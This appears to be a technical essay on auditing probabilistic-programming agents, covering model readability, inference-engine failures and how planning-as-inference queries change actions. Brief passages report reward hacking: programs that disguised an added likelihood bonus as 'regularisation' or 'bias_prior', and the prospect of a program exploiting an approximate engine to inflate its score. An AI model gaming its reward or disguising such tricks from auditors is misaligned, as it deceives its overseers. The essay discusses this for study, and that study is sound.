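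Even checking a model against data can't reveal every error because, as Xu and colleagues note, two programs can make identical predictions while representing different causes. The valve model could instead draw the alarm first, with probability 0.0585, and then draw a fault with probability 0.154 if the alarm sounds and 0.00106 if it doesn't. The joint distribution is the same, so no one could tell the two programs apart from a record of readings and faults. But an agent that read the second program causally would conclude that it could prevent most faults by disconnecting the alarm. A person who reads the program can see the mistake immediately, and this is perhaps the best reason to want a readable model.

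### Are explicit models really more readable?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that explicit models look readable mostly because of their labels. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and slippery. The mathematics does not depend on these labels, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature, exercise, sleep and the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random strings would not change what the model computes, but a reader would no longer know what it is about.

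Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. Someone who finds a variable named "tree" still has to check that it reliably tracks trees, just as a researcher has to check a neuron that seems to respond to trees. He adds that unlabeled neurons may be preferable, because nobody assumes they already know what an unlabeled neuron represents.

In the valve program, for example, nothing in the text shows that `fault` means a faulty valve. If the 0.01 came from maintenance records, it might be the rate at which engineers replaced valves, including sound ones replaced as a precaution. Some of the likelihood hackers' programs used more misleading names, labeling the added bonus "regularisation" or "bias_prior", as though it were ordinary statistical practice.

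Several replies to the post accept the argument about labels but reject the title. One commenter points out that an approach needing five unlabeled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one needing 5,000, but that the advantage is hardly worth having if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. A probabilistic programming researcher replies that people have built large symbolic models that remain understandable, such as game engines and epidemic simulators, although no single person understands the whole of one.

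Another reply is that auditors know from the start which inference algorithm an explicit-model agent runs on its network of probabilities. If researchers learned the same about a neural network after years of study, they would regard it as great progress, even if they couldn't yet say what the probabilities were about. SafeStan makes use of the same advantage. Its rules concern the structure of the program, so they work equally well if every variable has a misleading name. For example, a checker can confirm that the program observes each reading once, even though it can't confirm that `fault` means a fault.

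Scale remains the more serious difficulty. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, considers an AI whose programmers write facts about the world, such as "tires are usually black", directly into its source code. There are many types of tires, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Code that covered all this would be too long and complicated to understand in practice, simply because the world is complicated.

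So readability depends on the particular model rather than on the notation. The argument from readability is convincing for a valve controller, but it may fail altogether for an agent with a general model of the world. The engine would then be smaller and better understood than the model, and the first reason for leaving it out of the audit would no longer hold.

### What a limit promises

A convergence theorem like the one for InferX doesn't bound the error after any given number of steps. An engine could return zero for its first billion steps and start sampling properly afterward, and the theorem would still hold.

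A more realistic version uses the valve's Metropolis–Hastings engine, which proposes a switch at every step. Let $a$ be the probability that it moves from "no fault" to "fault" in one step, and $b$ the probability that it moves back. Its error after $n$ steps is

$$e_n = e_0\,(1-a-b)^n.$$

After an alarm, $a$ is about 0.18 and $b$ is 1, so each step leaves an error about 18% as large as the one before, with the opposite sign. If the engine instead proposes a switch only once in a million steps on average, its target is still 0.154 and the same convergence theorem applies, but $a+b$ falls to about 0.0000012. After a million steps, 31% of the original error remains, and the engine's probability of being in the "fault" state is only 0.107.

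No one would design such an engine for a valve, but samplers in large models can behave this way without being designed to, when two good explanations are so different that the sampler rarely moves from one to the other. Its output may then look stable for a long time because it has reached only one of them.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem in their own benchmark. Their inference engine was NUTS, a popular form of MCMC, run with two chains of 600 warm-up steps and 600 samples each. It failed to explore the correct version of two kinds of model, mixtures of several distributions and small Bayesian neural networks. Their tests therefore flagged correct programs as faulty, and the researchers left both kinds out of the main results. The same engine had worked well on simpler models, so specialists who checked it on those could not have certified it for the others. This weakens the claim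 that a general engine needs to be checked only once.

An inference engine can also converge to something other than the true posterior the model defines. If that posterior lies outside the family of distributions a variational engine searches, more computing time won't let the engine reach it.

A defender of the model view could restrict it to engines that provably converge and budgets known to be large enough. That is a reasonable position, but showing that the budget is large enough for a particular model requires examining the model and the engine together.

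### When the model depends on the engine

The model view also assumes that auditors can judge a model without knowing which engine will run it. One of the faults in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this assumption. Suppose a program describes how valve quality varies between factories, with each factory's value scattered around a common average. The program can draw each value directly from a normal distribution with that average and spread, or it can draw a standard normal value, multiply it by the spread and add the average. Both versions give the factories' values the same distribution.

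NUTS works well on the second version but poorly on the first. When the spread is small, all the factories' values must lie close together, and the sampler needs tiny steps to move among them. In the benchmark, the first version produced 104 numerical warnings, and the results of its two chains differed by more than the accepted limit. Xu and colleagues count it as a faulty program, although it has no fault in its declared meaning. The fix is to rewrite the model, but an auditor who looked only at what the model declares would have no reason to ask for that.

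Engineers may even do better with a model that is wrong. In *Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model*, Wainwright (2006) studied models of many linked variables, such as the pixels of an image, each of which tends to resemble its neighbors. He wanted to fit the model's parameters to data and then use the model to clean up new, noisy data. Exact inference required too much computation, so he used the same approximation for both steps. The fitted parameters would have been wrong even with unlimited data. He proved that wrong parameters can be an advantage when computing power is limited, because their errors partly cancel the errors in the predictions.

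The valve shows the same effect in miniature. If the engineers lower the prior from 0.01 to about 0.0085, the engine stopped after one step returns the correct 0.154 after an alarm instead of 0.182:

| Prior in the model | One-step engine after an alarm | Exact engine after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the true rate) | 0.182 | 0.154 |
| 0.0085 | 0.154 | 0.133 |

An auditor who compared the model with the factory's records would ask the manufacturer to restore the prior to 0.01, and the controller's answers after an alarm would get worse. The lower prior only partly cancels the engine's error. When the alarm is silent, it makes the one-step engine return 0.0009 when the correct figure is 0.00106.

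Those who favor auditing the model alone have a good reply to this, which is that the manufacturer should fix the engine, and that with an exact engine the tuned prior would give 0.133. But this reply works only if the manufacturer can use a better engine. Otherwise the auditor is recommending a change that makes the deployed controller less accurate.

This can also happen without engineers tuning the model on purpose. Many learning algorithms run the engine on a training example, compare its answer with the correct one and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the difference. They change the parameters even if the parameters were right and the engine was wrong. Kulesza and Pereira (2007), in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, showed that learning can fail in this way even when the approximation comes with a rigorous guarantee of quality. One reason is that there may be no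 parameters that reliably give good predictions with an approximate engine, even though good ones exist for an exact engine. Another is that the engine's answers can respond to parameter changes in ways that lead the learning algorithm in the wrong direction. They also prove positive results for some pairings of learning algorithm and approximation, so whether learning fails depends on the pairing.

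In a system that learns its theories, the inference engine can affect which theories enter the world model, as well as the numbers computed from them. Bengio and colleagues' plan for working with finite compute includes a penalty on computational complexity, which makes the system less likely to accept theories that take a lot of compute to reason with. The penalty is sensible, because a theory that nobody can compute with is of little use, but it means that the engine's limits help determine which theories are accepted. An auditor could still read those theories, but couldn't explain why the system accepted them over more accurate ones without knowing the engine's limits.

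Likelihood hacking could also move from the model to the engine. The safe language prevents a program from inflating its true total, but in the coin experiment the reward was an engine's estimate of that total. A program could in principle obey all three rules and still earn a high score by causing the engine to overestimate. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that approximate inference makes this possible and leave it to future work. In one of their training runs, GPT-5.2 judged 9,203 programs and gave none of them its separate label for programs that exploited the evaluator while keeping a proper total.

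## How far can an inference engine's answers depart from the model's?

An inference engine can return a wrong posterior because the problem is too hard for any fast algorithm, because the engine's code or design is defective, or because a correct algorithm stopped too early or searched among the wrong distributions.

### What no engine can guarantee

Gregory Cooper (1990) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that could always do it in time polynomial in the size of the network would give us polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of puzzles and scheduling problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithms exist.

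The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for some variables that make a formula true, such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)". The network flips a fair coin for each variable and has a final node that is true exactly when the formula is. With $n$ variables,

$$P(\text{final node is true}) = \frac{\text{number of solutions}}{2^n},$$

so an engine that computed this probability exactly would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. It would even count the solutions, which is why Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, call inference #P-hard, the corresponding term for counting problems.

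Cooper's theorem left open whether approximate answers are easy. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-hard*, showed that in general they aren't. No fast algorithm can guarantee a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5, unless the same class of puzzles is easy. This is a very weak guarantee, since an engine that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

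To see why, suppose an engine did have such a guarantee. We condition the puzzle's network on the final node being true and ask for the probability that A is true. The engine must return more than 0.5 if A is true in every solution, since the right answer is then 1, and less than 0.5 if A is false in every solution. Rounding the answer to true or false therefore always gives A a value that it has in at least one solution. We then fix A at that value and repeat the process for B and each remaining variable, which solves the puzzle with one query per variable.

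The difficulty comes from conditioning on an improbable event. With no observations to condition on, an engine can estimate an event's probability by running the program forward 10,000 times, and the estimate will usually be within 0.01 of the right answer, however large the network is. But if a puzzle with 30 true-or-false variables has a single solution, fewer than one run in a billion will solve it, so a rejection sampler that conditions on the puzzle being solved would discard almost every run.

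With continuous quantities, an inference engine may be unable to compute the model's answer, even with unlimited time. In *Noncomputable Conditional Distributions* (2011), Ackerman, Freer and Roy constructed a pair of random quantities that a program can easily sample, although no algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the other. Such an algorithm could also decide which programs eventually halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible. They also showed that the problem goes away if the observation includes independent random noise with a sufficiently well-behaved density. Most physical sensors are noisy, so the impossibility result is less threatening to an agent than it first appears.

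These theorems are all about the worst case. They show that some models defeat any given fast engine, but not that ordinary models do. After an alarm, a rejection sampler for the valve keeps about one run in 17, which is workable. Exact inference is also fast in any tree-shaped network whose variables each have only a few possible values. But the theorems do rule out a guarantee that a fast general-purpose engine will be accurate on every model. This is another problem for the argument that specialists need to check an engine only once.

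### Defects in the engine

Dutta, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *Storm* that running a simple ten-line Stan program can execute more than 6,000 lines of Stan's own code. Any of those lines could contain a mistake, and some mistakes are in the algorithm's design. Ścibior and colleagues attribute the wrong acceptance ratio to an early version of "lightweight" Metropolis–Hastings, a method that turns an ordinary programming language into a probabilistic one by rerunning the program with some of its random choices changed. Their reference to an early version suggests that a later one corrected the error.

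Hur and colleagues report a different design error in Stan and in R2, a tool from Microsoft Research. One of their test programs assigns the same variable twice:

```
x ~ Gaussian(10, 20)
x ~ Gaussian(20, 30)
return x
```

The second line overwrites the first, so in their language the program defines a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 30. A Metropolis–Hastings engine proposes a new run by starting from the values in the previous one, which here include two values of `x`, one from each line. Hur and colleagues say that R2 and Stan use the last value for every assignment, so the first line's new value would depend on the second line's old value. The acceptance ratio is then wrong, and the engine converges to the wrong distribution. On all five of their small test programs, InferX, which records every value, gave the right answer, while R2 and Stan gave wrong ones.

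They don't report a fix for either tool, and Stan may not have needed one. As Dutta and colleagues explain, a `~` line in Stan adds the logarithm of a density to a running total rather than drawing a value, so two such lines for the same variable multiply the two densities. On that reading, the program defines a normal distribution with mean 13.1 and standard deviation 16.6, and an engine that returned 20 and 30 would be wrong. I suspect this explains at least some of Stan's reported errors. If so, an auditor could read the same three lines as Hur and colleagues did and approve a model that defines a different distribution from the one the auditor had in mind.

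Dutta and colleagues searched more broadly for engine defects. They went through the development histories of three probabilistic programming systems, Stan, Pyro and Edward, and found 118 bug fixes specific to probabilistic inference. They then built ProbFuzz, which generates thousands of small probabilistic programs from templates, runs them, and checks for crashes, invalid numbers and results that differ between systems.

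| Kind of bug | Already fixed by developers | New bugs that ProbFuzz found |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or accuracy | 35 | 5 |
| Data dimensions or boundary values | 38 | 54 |
| Numerical | 19 | 3 |
| Language or translation | 26 | 5 |
| Total | 118 | 67 |

The developers accepted 51 of the 67 new bugs and rejected eight. Seven were still pending when the paper appeared, and someone had already fixed the last one. Thirty of the accepted bugs were in a single contribution to PyTorch, the general machine learning library that Pyro is built on. An auditor examining the engine therefore has to decide which of its underlying libraries to include.

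The total of 67 makes the engines look worse than they were, because most of the new bugs were missing checks on the size or range of an input. These usually cause a crash or an invalid number, which an agent's developers are likely to notice. The accuracy bugs are more worrying because they produce plausible answers. The older ones included formulas with missing terms and an algorithm that counted certain variables twice.

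One of the accuracy problems shows how hard it can be to assign blame. ProbFuzz generated a program that fits a line to data in which every $y$ is exactly seven times $x$, so the slope should be about 7. Edward, Pyro and the older system BUGS all gave about that value, but Stan's answer was close to 1. The program's noise parameter had to lie between 0 and 1, but the Stan version didn't declare those limits. Stan's sampler kept trying values outside them, where the density is undefined, and never recovered. Stan printed warnings, but its answers are often right despite such warnings.

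Declaring the limits in the model made Stan return 7.0. Stan's developers often recommend this remedy, and Dutta and colleagues link it to a "folk theorem" in the Stan community that bad inference results should be fixed by changing the model. They object that this assumes the user already knows roughly the right answer. At the time, the developers had proposed a "pedantic mode" that would warn about such models in advance, but the engine itself was unchanged.

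More recent work has focused on testing models. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, turned the advice in a popular statistics textbook into 17 automatic tests and tried them on 59 PyMC models. They warn that an ordinary programming error can produce a wrong posterior with a plausible mean without crashing the program. They also note that when a sampler converges poorly, it is difficult to tell whether the problem is hard, the model is broken or its assumptions are wrong.

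### A sampler that finds only one explanation

A correct sampler can give wrong answers when it rarely moves between two good explanations. Suppose, for example, that an alarm sounds if and only if the valve, the pump or both are faulty. The faults are independent, with prior probabilities of 6 in a million for the valve and 4 in a million for the pump. After an alarm, the exact posterior probability is 0.6 that only the valve is faulty, 0.4 that only the pump is, and about 0.0000024 that both are.

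At each step, a Metropolis–Hastings engine picks the valve or the pump at random and proposes switching it between sound and faulty. Say the engine starts from "valve faulty". It can't switch the valve to sound, because nothing would then explain the alarm. It can reach "pump faulty" only through the state in which both are faulty, and it accepts a move into that state with a probability of 4 in a million. Reaching "pump faulty" therefore takes a million steps on average.

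| Steps taken | Probability that the engine's current state is "pump faulty" |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.088 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.367 |
| Limit | 0.400 |

About 99% of runs with 10,000 steps never reach the possibility that the pump is the cause. They therefore give the valve a 100% chance of being faulty and the pump 0%, although the model gives the pump a 40% chance of being the cause. The error is 0.4 in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

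Statisticians call each of these separate peaks of probability a *mode*. The engineers could solve this problem by adding a move that switches both components at once. The engine would accept that move two times in three when going from valve to pump, and every time when going back. But the engineers would have to know, or at least suspect, that the second mode exists.

A posterior with only one mode can also be hard to sample. The version of the factory model that NUTS handled poorly has a posterior shaped like a *funnel*, in which one variable controls how widely the others can spread. Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *posteriordb* that three standard types of MCMC all fail to sample a well-known funnel in finite time, even though theorems guarantee that they converge.

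### An approximation that is too narrow

The most common type of variational engine, called *mean-field*, approximates the posterior with a distribution in which all the variables are independent, so it cannot represent correlations between them. If the true posterior has strong correlations, the engine also gets the uncertainty about each single variable wrong.

Take two normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.95. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give a formula for the best mean-field approximation to any such posterior. If $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix, the approximation has the correct means, and its variances are

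$$\Psi_{ii} = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

For two variables with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, this equals $1-\rho^2$, which here is $1 - 0.9025 = 0.0975$. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.31 instead of 1.

| | True posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each variable | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each variable | 1 | 0.0975 |
| Probability that the first variable exceeds 1 | 0.159 | 0.0007 |

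Under the model, this variable exceeds 1 about once in six times, but under the engine's answer, which is the best in its family, it does so only about once in 1,500. If 1 is a safety limit, the engine understates the risk by a factor of more than 200.

The figure 0.0975 is the variance the first variable would have if we knew the exact value of the second. The approximation therefore gives each variable's uncertainty as though all the others were known.

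This happens because of the quantity that the engine minimizes. Most variational engines minimize the KL divergence from the approximation $q$ to the posterior $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,dz,$$

which becomes very large if $q$ puts much probability where $p$ has almost none. In the true posterior, the two variables nearly always move together, so the point (1, 1) is about 290 million times as probable as (1, −1). An approximation with independent variables and equal spread in both directions has to treat the two points alike. The engine avoids the heavy penalty at (1, −1) by pulling everything in toward the center. Minimizing the KL divergence in the opposite order, from $p$ to $q$, would give the correct variance of 1. But this requires averages over the true posterior, which is what the engine is unable to compute in the first place.

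Margossian and Saul prove that for normal posteriors the mean-field variances are never too large, and that at least one is too small whenever any variables are correlated. They also prove that if every pair among $n$ variables has the same positive correlation, the engine's own measure of success, the KL divergence, shrinks to zero per variable as $n$ grows, while the variances stay too small. With a correlation of 0.95, the variances approach one-twentieth of their true values. The engine can therefore score almost perfectly per variable and still badly understate the uncertainty about each one. ProbFuzz's accuracy check would miss this error too, since it compares only the means.

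Real posteriors are rarely exactly normal. In Margossian and Saul's experiments on other models, the approximation understated variances on average, though not in every case. *Variational Inference for Fully Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in regression models with grouped data, especially for the variables that describe how much the groups differ, but found variational methods fast and reliable in simple models with few variables. *Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026) tried several engines on Prophet, a forecasting model from Facebook. Compared with NUTS, Stan-style mean-field inference was overconfident about the slope of the trend, while a version that allows correlations was underconfident. An auditor therefore can't correct for the error by widening every answer from a variational engine.

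Changing coordinates can remove the error in the two-variable example, because the sum and difference of the two variables are independent and a mean-field approximation to them is therefore exact. *Rotated Mean-Field Variational Inference and Iterative Gaussianization* (2025) automates this by rotating the coordinates before running the engine, which leaves the model itself unchanged. On 12 small posteriors of two to eight variables, the rotated version was generally closer to samples from NUTS than the unrotated one, often by a large margin.

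### Engines compared on the same models

These examples show how large an error can be, but not how often large errors occur. The best resource for finding out is posteriordb, a public database that Magnusson and colleagues built for testing inference engines. It contains 147 posteriors from 120 models, which range from textbook examples to models of Covid-19 epidemics. For 46 of the posteriors, it also supplies at least 10,000 high-quality reference samples. With 10,000 independent samples, the error in a variable's estimated mean is typically about 1% of that variable's standard deviation, so any much larger discrepancy must come from the engine under test.

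Magnusson and colleagues describe a comparison of three engines on 20 of these posteriors. The engines were Pathfinder, a fast variational engine that fits normal distributions along an optimizer's path; ADVI, Stan's older variational engine; and the first phase of NUTS's warm-up, which is much shorter than a normal NUTS run. Each engine ran 100 times on each posterior. The comparison measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the engine's samples would have to move, on average, to match the reference.

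| Engine | Typical error compared with Pathfinder's |
|---|---|
| Mean-field ADVI | More than double on 8 of the 20 posteriors, but less than a tenth on one |
| First phase of NUTS warm-up | More than double on 7 of the 20 |

The exception in the first row is a multimodal model of basketball plays. Pathfinder's optimizer can get stuck in a minor mode, whereas ADVI can escape because its search includes random noise. ADVI is usually worse than Pathfinder but was more than ten times better on this model, so picking an engine by average performance would have meant picking the wrong one here. These figures are ratios between engines, so they don't show how large any engine's error was.

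Part of a variational engine's error comes from its optimizer, which may not find the best approximation in the family. Campbell, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference*, ran 56 optimizers, each with a fixed default setting, on 1,092 problems based on posteriordb. The problems were of four types, depending on what the optimizer had to find, and most of the optimizers failed on more than about 20% of the problems of at least one type. The strongest optimizer overall, a version of the widely used Adam, came first on only about 7% of the problems.

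Encouragingly, a panel of five optimizers rarely failed and usually came close to the best performance of any of the 56. But Campbell and colleagues measured how well each optimizer optimized its objective, not how far its result was from the true posterior. In the example with two correlated variables, even a perfect optimizer would return a variance of 0.0975.

Comparisons of this kind also tend to leave out the hardest cases. *Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence* (2026) compared Stan's version of NUTS with a newer one, nutpie, which typically needed about a quarter less computation for the same amount of information. The comparison excluded some exceptionally slow models and any on which none of the samplers converged.

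The reference samples in posteriordb have a similar bias. Most come from long runs of NUTS that passed strict checks, so they exist mainly for posteriors that NUTS handles well. This limitation can sometimes be avoided. For one well-known funnel, a model of coaching programs in eight schools, Magnusson and colleagues sampled from an equivalent form of the model instead. But 101 of the 147 posteriors have no reference samples, including some of those an engine is most likely to get wrong.

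## Can one model yield different plans even when inference is exact?

An engine with none of these faults would always return exact answers, but the same model could still lead to different actions, depending on how the agent queries the engine. The valve controller requests a posterior and then compares two expected utilities. An agent that has to choose several moves in a row often puts its goals into the model and queries the engine for actions directly. This is called *planning as inference*, and the query can take several forms.

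### How a decision becomes a query

The designer starts with the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state $x_{t+1}$ given the current state $x_t$ and action $a_t$. The designer then adds a factor for each reward $R_t$, usually its exponential, so that a run of the model counts for more if it earns more. The total weight of a run is

$$f(x,a) = P(x_1)\prod_t P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\,e^{R_t}.$$

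*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) interprets these weights probabilistically. Each step gets a yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", which is true with probability $e^{R_t}$. The agent conditions on every step having been optimal and infers which actions it probably took. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so rewards can't be positive. The designer can ensure this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, which doesn't change any comparison.

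The formula for $f$ contains no rule for choosing actions, so the query has to supply one. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers use the phrase "planning as inference" for several different queries. A small example shows how they differ. An agent chooses A or B and then makes a second move, "heads" or "tails". After A, it succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever the second move is. B reveals the result of a fair coin toss before the second move, and the agent succeeds if that move matches the coin. Success has weight 1 and failure weight 0.

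| Query | What it scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | Chance of success if the second move is random | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Most probable trajectory (MAP) | Probability of the single likeliest successful run | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Marginal MAP | Chance of success of the best sequence of moves fixed in advance | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Planning inference | Chance of success of the best policy, which can react to the coin | 0.6 | 1 |

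The first three queries choose A, while planning inference chooses B and always succeeds. Every number in the table is exact, and every row uses the same dynamics and rewards.

Marginal MAP fails because it fixes the guess, "heads" or "tails", before the coin is visible. Replanning after every move doesn't help. If the agent chose B, it would see the coin and match it, but it never chooses B because its first query leaves out the value of being able to react later.

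Another weakness of MAP is that it counts only one run. If the model distinguished six equally likely ways for A to succeed, MAP would score A at 0.1 and switch to B, although A's chance of success would still be 0.6.

### The entropy terms

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that all four queries solve nearly the same optimization problem. The engine searches for a distribution $q$ over whole runs that maximizes

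$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log f(x,a)] + H^{\text{type}}(q).$$

The first term favors runs with a high weight, and all the queries share it. The second is an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it differs from query to query. Leaving out a term for the first state, these are the contributions of each step:

| Query | Entropy term for each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference, with $N_a$ equally likely actions | $H(x_{t+1}, a_t \mid x_t) - \log N_a$ |
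| MAP | $0$ |
| Marginal MAP | $H(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) - I(x_t; a_t)$ |
| Planning inference | $H(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$ |

$I(x_t; a_t)$ is the mutual information between state and action. It measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the agent's action. It is zero for a fixed sequence of moves and positive for a plan whose actions depend on the state.

In the coin example, the plan of choosing B and matching the coin has two possible runs, each with probability 1/2, so the first term is $\log \tfrac12 = -0.693$. Planning inference adds the entropy of the coin, +0.693, for a total of 0, and $e^0 = 1$ is the plan's true chance of success. Marginal MAP adds the same entropy but subtracts the mutual information, which is also 0.693 because the coin determines the second move. Its total is −0.693, and $e^{-0.693} = 0.5$. Marginal MAP therefore penalizes the plan for reacting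 to the coin, and this penalty makes A score higher.

These formulas also rank the best scores each method can reach: planning inference scores at least as high as marginal MAP, and marginal MAP scores at least as high as both MAP and marginal inference with equally likely actions. Of the last three, marginal MAP therefore comes closest to the true value, but it is hard to compute even in simple chain-shaped models where planning inference is easy. If nothing in the world is random, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all agree, because the agent has nothing to react to.

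### How much the query matters in practice

To measure the effect of randomness, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 decision problems with four time steps and a single reward at the end. The problems ranged from almost deterministic to almost completely random, and were small enough for each query to be answered exactly. They also ran value belief propagation (VBP), their approximate algorithm for planning inference. In highly random problems, VBP chose better actions than exact versions of the other three queries. In nearly deterministic ones, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better than VBP. Using the right query therefore mattered more than computing the answer exactly, but only when the problem was random enough for the queries to differ.

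Another problem was designed to expose planners that can't take into account their ability to react later. The agent must be in a goal state at the last of seven time steps. It controls a knob with settings from 0 to 5. At 5, the agent can reach the goal with certainty, but the correct move depends on where it is. At 0, any move works from anywhere outside the goal, but the reward falls from 1 to 0.33. VBP left the knob at 5, waited, and jumped to the goal at the end, earning 1. A planner based on marginal MAP spent its first five moves turning the knob down to 0 and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. A perfect MAP agent would earn about 0.13 on average.

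An auditor who saw only the second agent's behavior might well approve of its caution. The agent gave up two-thirds of the reward to make its surroundings more predictable, although nothing in its reward function favors predictability. Its actions came from a query that couldn't represent a plan of the form "look first, then decide".

The differences were smaller on standard problems. The researchers used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems each. VBP did about as well as the best existing methods on the four domains that were nearly deterministic. It clearly beat the marginal MAP planner on the other two, which simulate a computer network and a noisy version of Conway's Game of Life. None of the six was as random as the synthetic problems where VBP had its largest advantage.

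### Optimism from exponentiated rewards

The coin example avoids another difficulty because its only outcomes are success and failure. With rewards of different sizes, the exponential can make an agent reckless. Suppose it can have a sure reward of 1 or a 10% chance of 5. The expected reward of the gamble is only 0.5, but the weights are

$$e^1 \approx 2.72 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\,e^5 + 0.9\,e^0 \approx 15.7,$$

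so the gamble wins easily.

Levine explains this as a consequence of conditioning on success. The agent infers what probably happened given that everything went well, and this inference covers its luck as well as its actions. In this example, conditioning raises the chance that the gamble succeeds from 10% to 94%, so the agent in effect plans as though it had some control over chance.

With the same query, the valve controller would run the valve after an alarm, although the expected utility of doing so is −768. Running the valve has a weight of $0.846\,e^{1} + 0.154\,e^{-5000} \approx 2.30$, compared with $e^0 = 1$ for holding. Raising the penalty for running a faulty valve from 5,000 to 5 million would not change the decision, because that outcome already adds almost nothing to the weight.

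Planning inference doesn't remove this optimism, because it also averages exponentiated rewards. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues control the effect with a number $\lambda$, which multiplies every reward before the exponential. A policy's score is then

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the total reward. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary expected reward. The valve controller would hold after an alarm only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.17, and after a silent reading only if it were below about 0.001. Changing $\lambda$ has the same effect on the choice as changing the units of reward. An agent that maximizes expected utility makes the same choices whether its designers count in dollars or cents, but one that uses this query with a fixed $\lambda$ may not.

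Levine's correction is to stop the engine from revising the dynamics. It can still adjust the probabilities of actions, but those of events must stay as the model gives them. In the uncorrected version, the value of an action is

$$Q(x_t,a_t) = R_t + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(x_{t+1})}\right],$$

where $V$ is the value of the next state. One very good outcome can dominate that average. In the corrected version it is

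$$Q(x_t,a_t) = R_t + \mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1})\right].$$

The gamble's weight falls from 15.7 to $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, which makes the sure reward the more probable choice. The agent's policy is still random, because the corrected query maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. The agent gambles 38% of the time if it samples its action from that policy, but never if it takes the most probable action.

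This correction leaves $f$ unchanged, which is the important point for an auditor. The reckless agent and the corrected one have the same dynamics and rewards, written in the same way. Levine finds it slightly unsatisfying that the fix departs from the usual method of writing down a model and conditioning on it.

In other cases, the difference does appear in the program. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) treats the entire policy as the unknown and weights it by $e$ raised to its expected reward. To define this query, a program has to average the rewards from a policy's runs before taking the exponential. A program that simulates one run and passes the exponential of its reward to `score` defines the optimistic query instead. A careful reader could spot the difference, although both versions look like reasonable ways to reward a good policy.

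For a single decision, Tolpin's query and Levine's corrected one give the same probabilities. The probabilities differ when an agent can return to the same choice. In one of Tolpin's examples, the first option gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The second gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the start. Tolpin's query chooses the first option with probability 0.73, compared with 0.55 for the corrected query. The corrected query gives the agent another bonus for unpredictability each time it chooses again, so returning has some value. Under Tolpin's query, the agent draws one policy and keeps to it.

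### Queries that value information

Some queries also reward an agent for learning. In *active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, agents act both to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty. They do this by minimizing a quantity called expected free energy, which *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) divides into three parts. Risk is the gap between the states the agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be in the states it expects to reach. Novelty, which lowers the total, is how much the agent expects to learn about the fixed but unknown features of its world.

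Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, compares such a query with Q-MDP, an older planning method that considers only reward, using exact calculations on a shared model. The agent is in a maze with a reward in one of two arms, and a cue elsewhere shows which. An agent whose query required enough information visited the cue first and reached the reward in all 200 trials, while Q-MDP chose the wrong arm in 18% of trials. Q-MDP makes the opposite mistake to marginal MAP: it assumes that all uncertainty will soon disappear on its own, so it gives no value to visiting the cue. In Kouw's formulation, a single multiplier sets the weight of information. Setting it to 1 makes the agent minimize expected free energy, and setting it to 0 removes the drive to seek information without changing the dynamics or goals.

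Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, make the separation explicit. They describe a planning method as three choices: the model, the role of each variable (whether the agent controls it, observes it or has to infer it) and the entropy correction that selects the objective. What makes a method active inference, on their account, lies entirely in the entropy correction. They tested several corrections in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each combination:

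| Entropy correction | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (marginal inference) | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and dynamics | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
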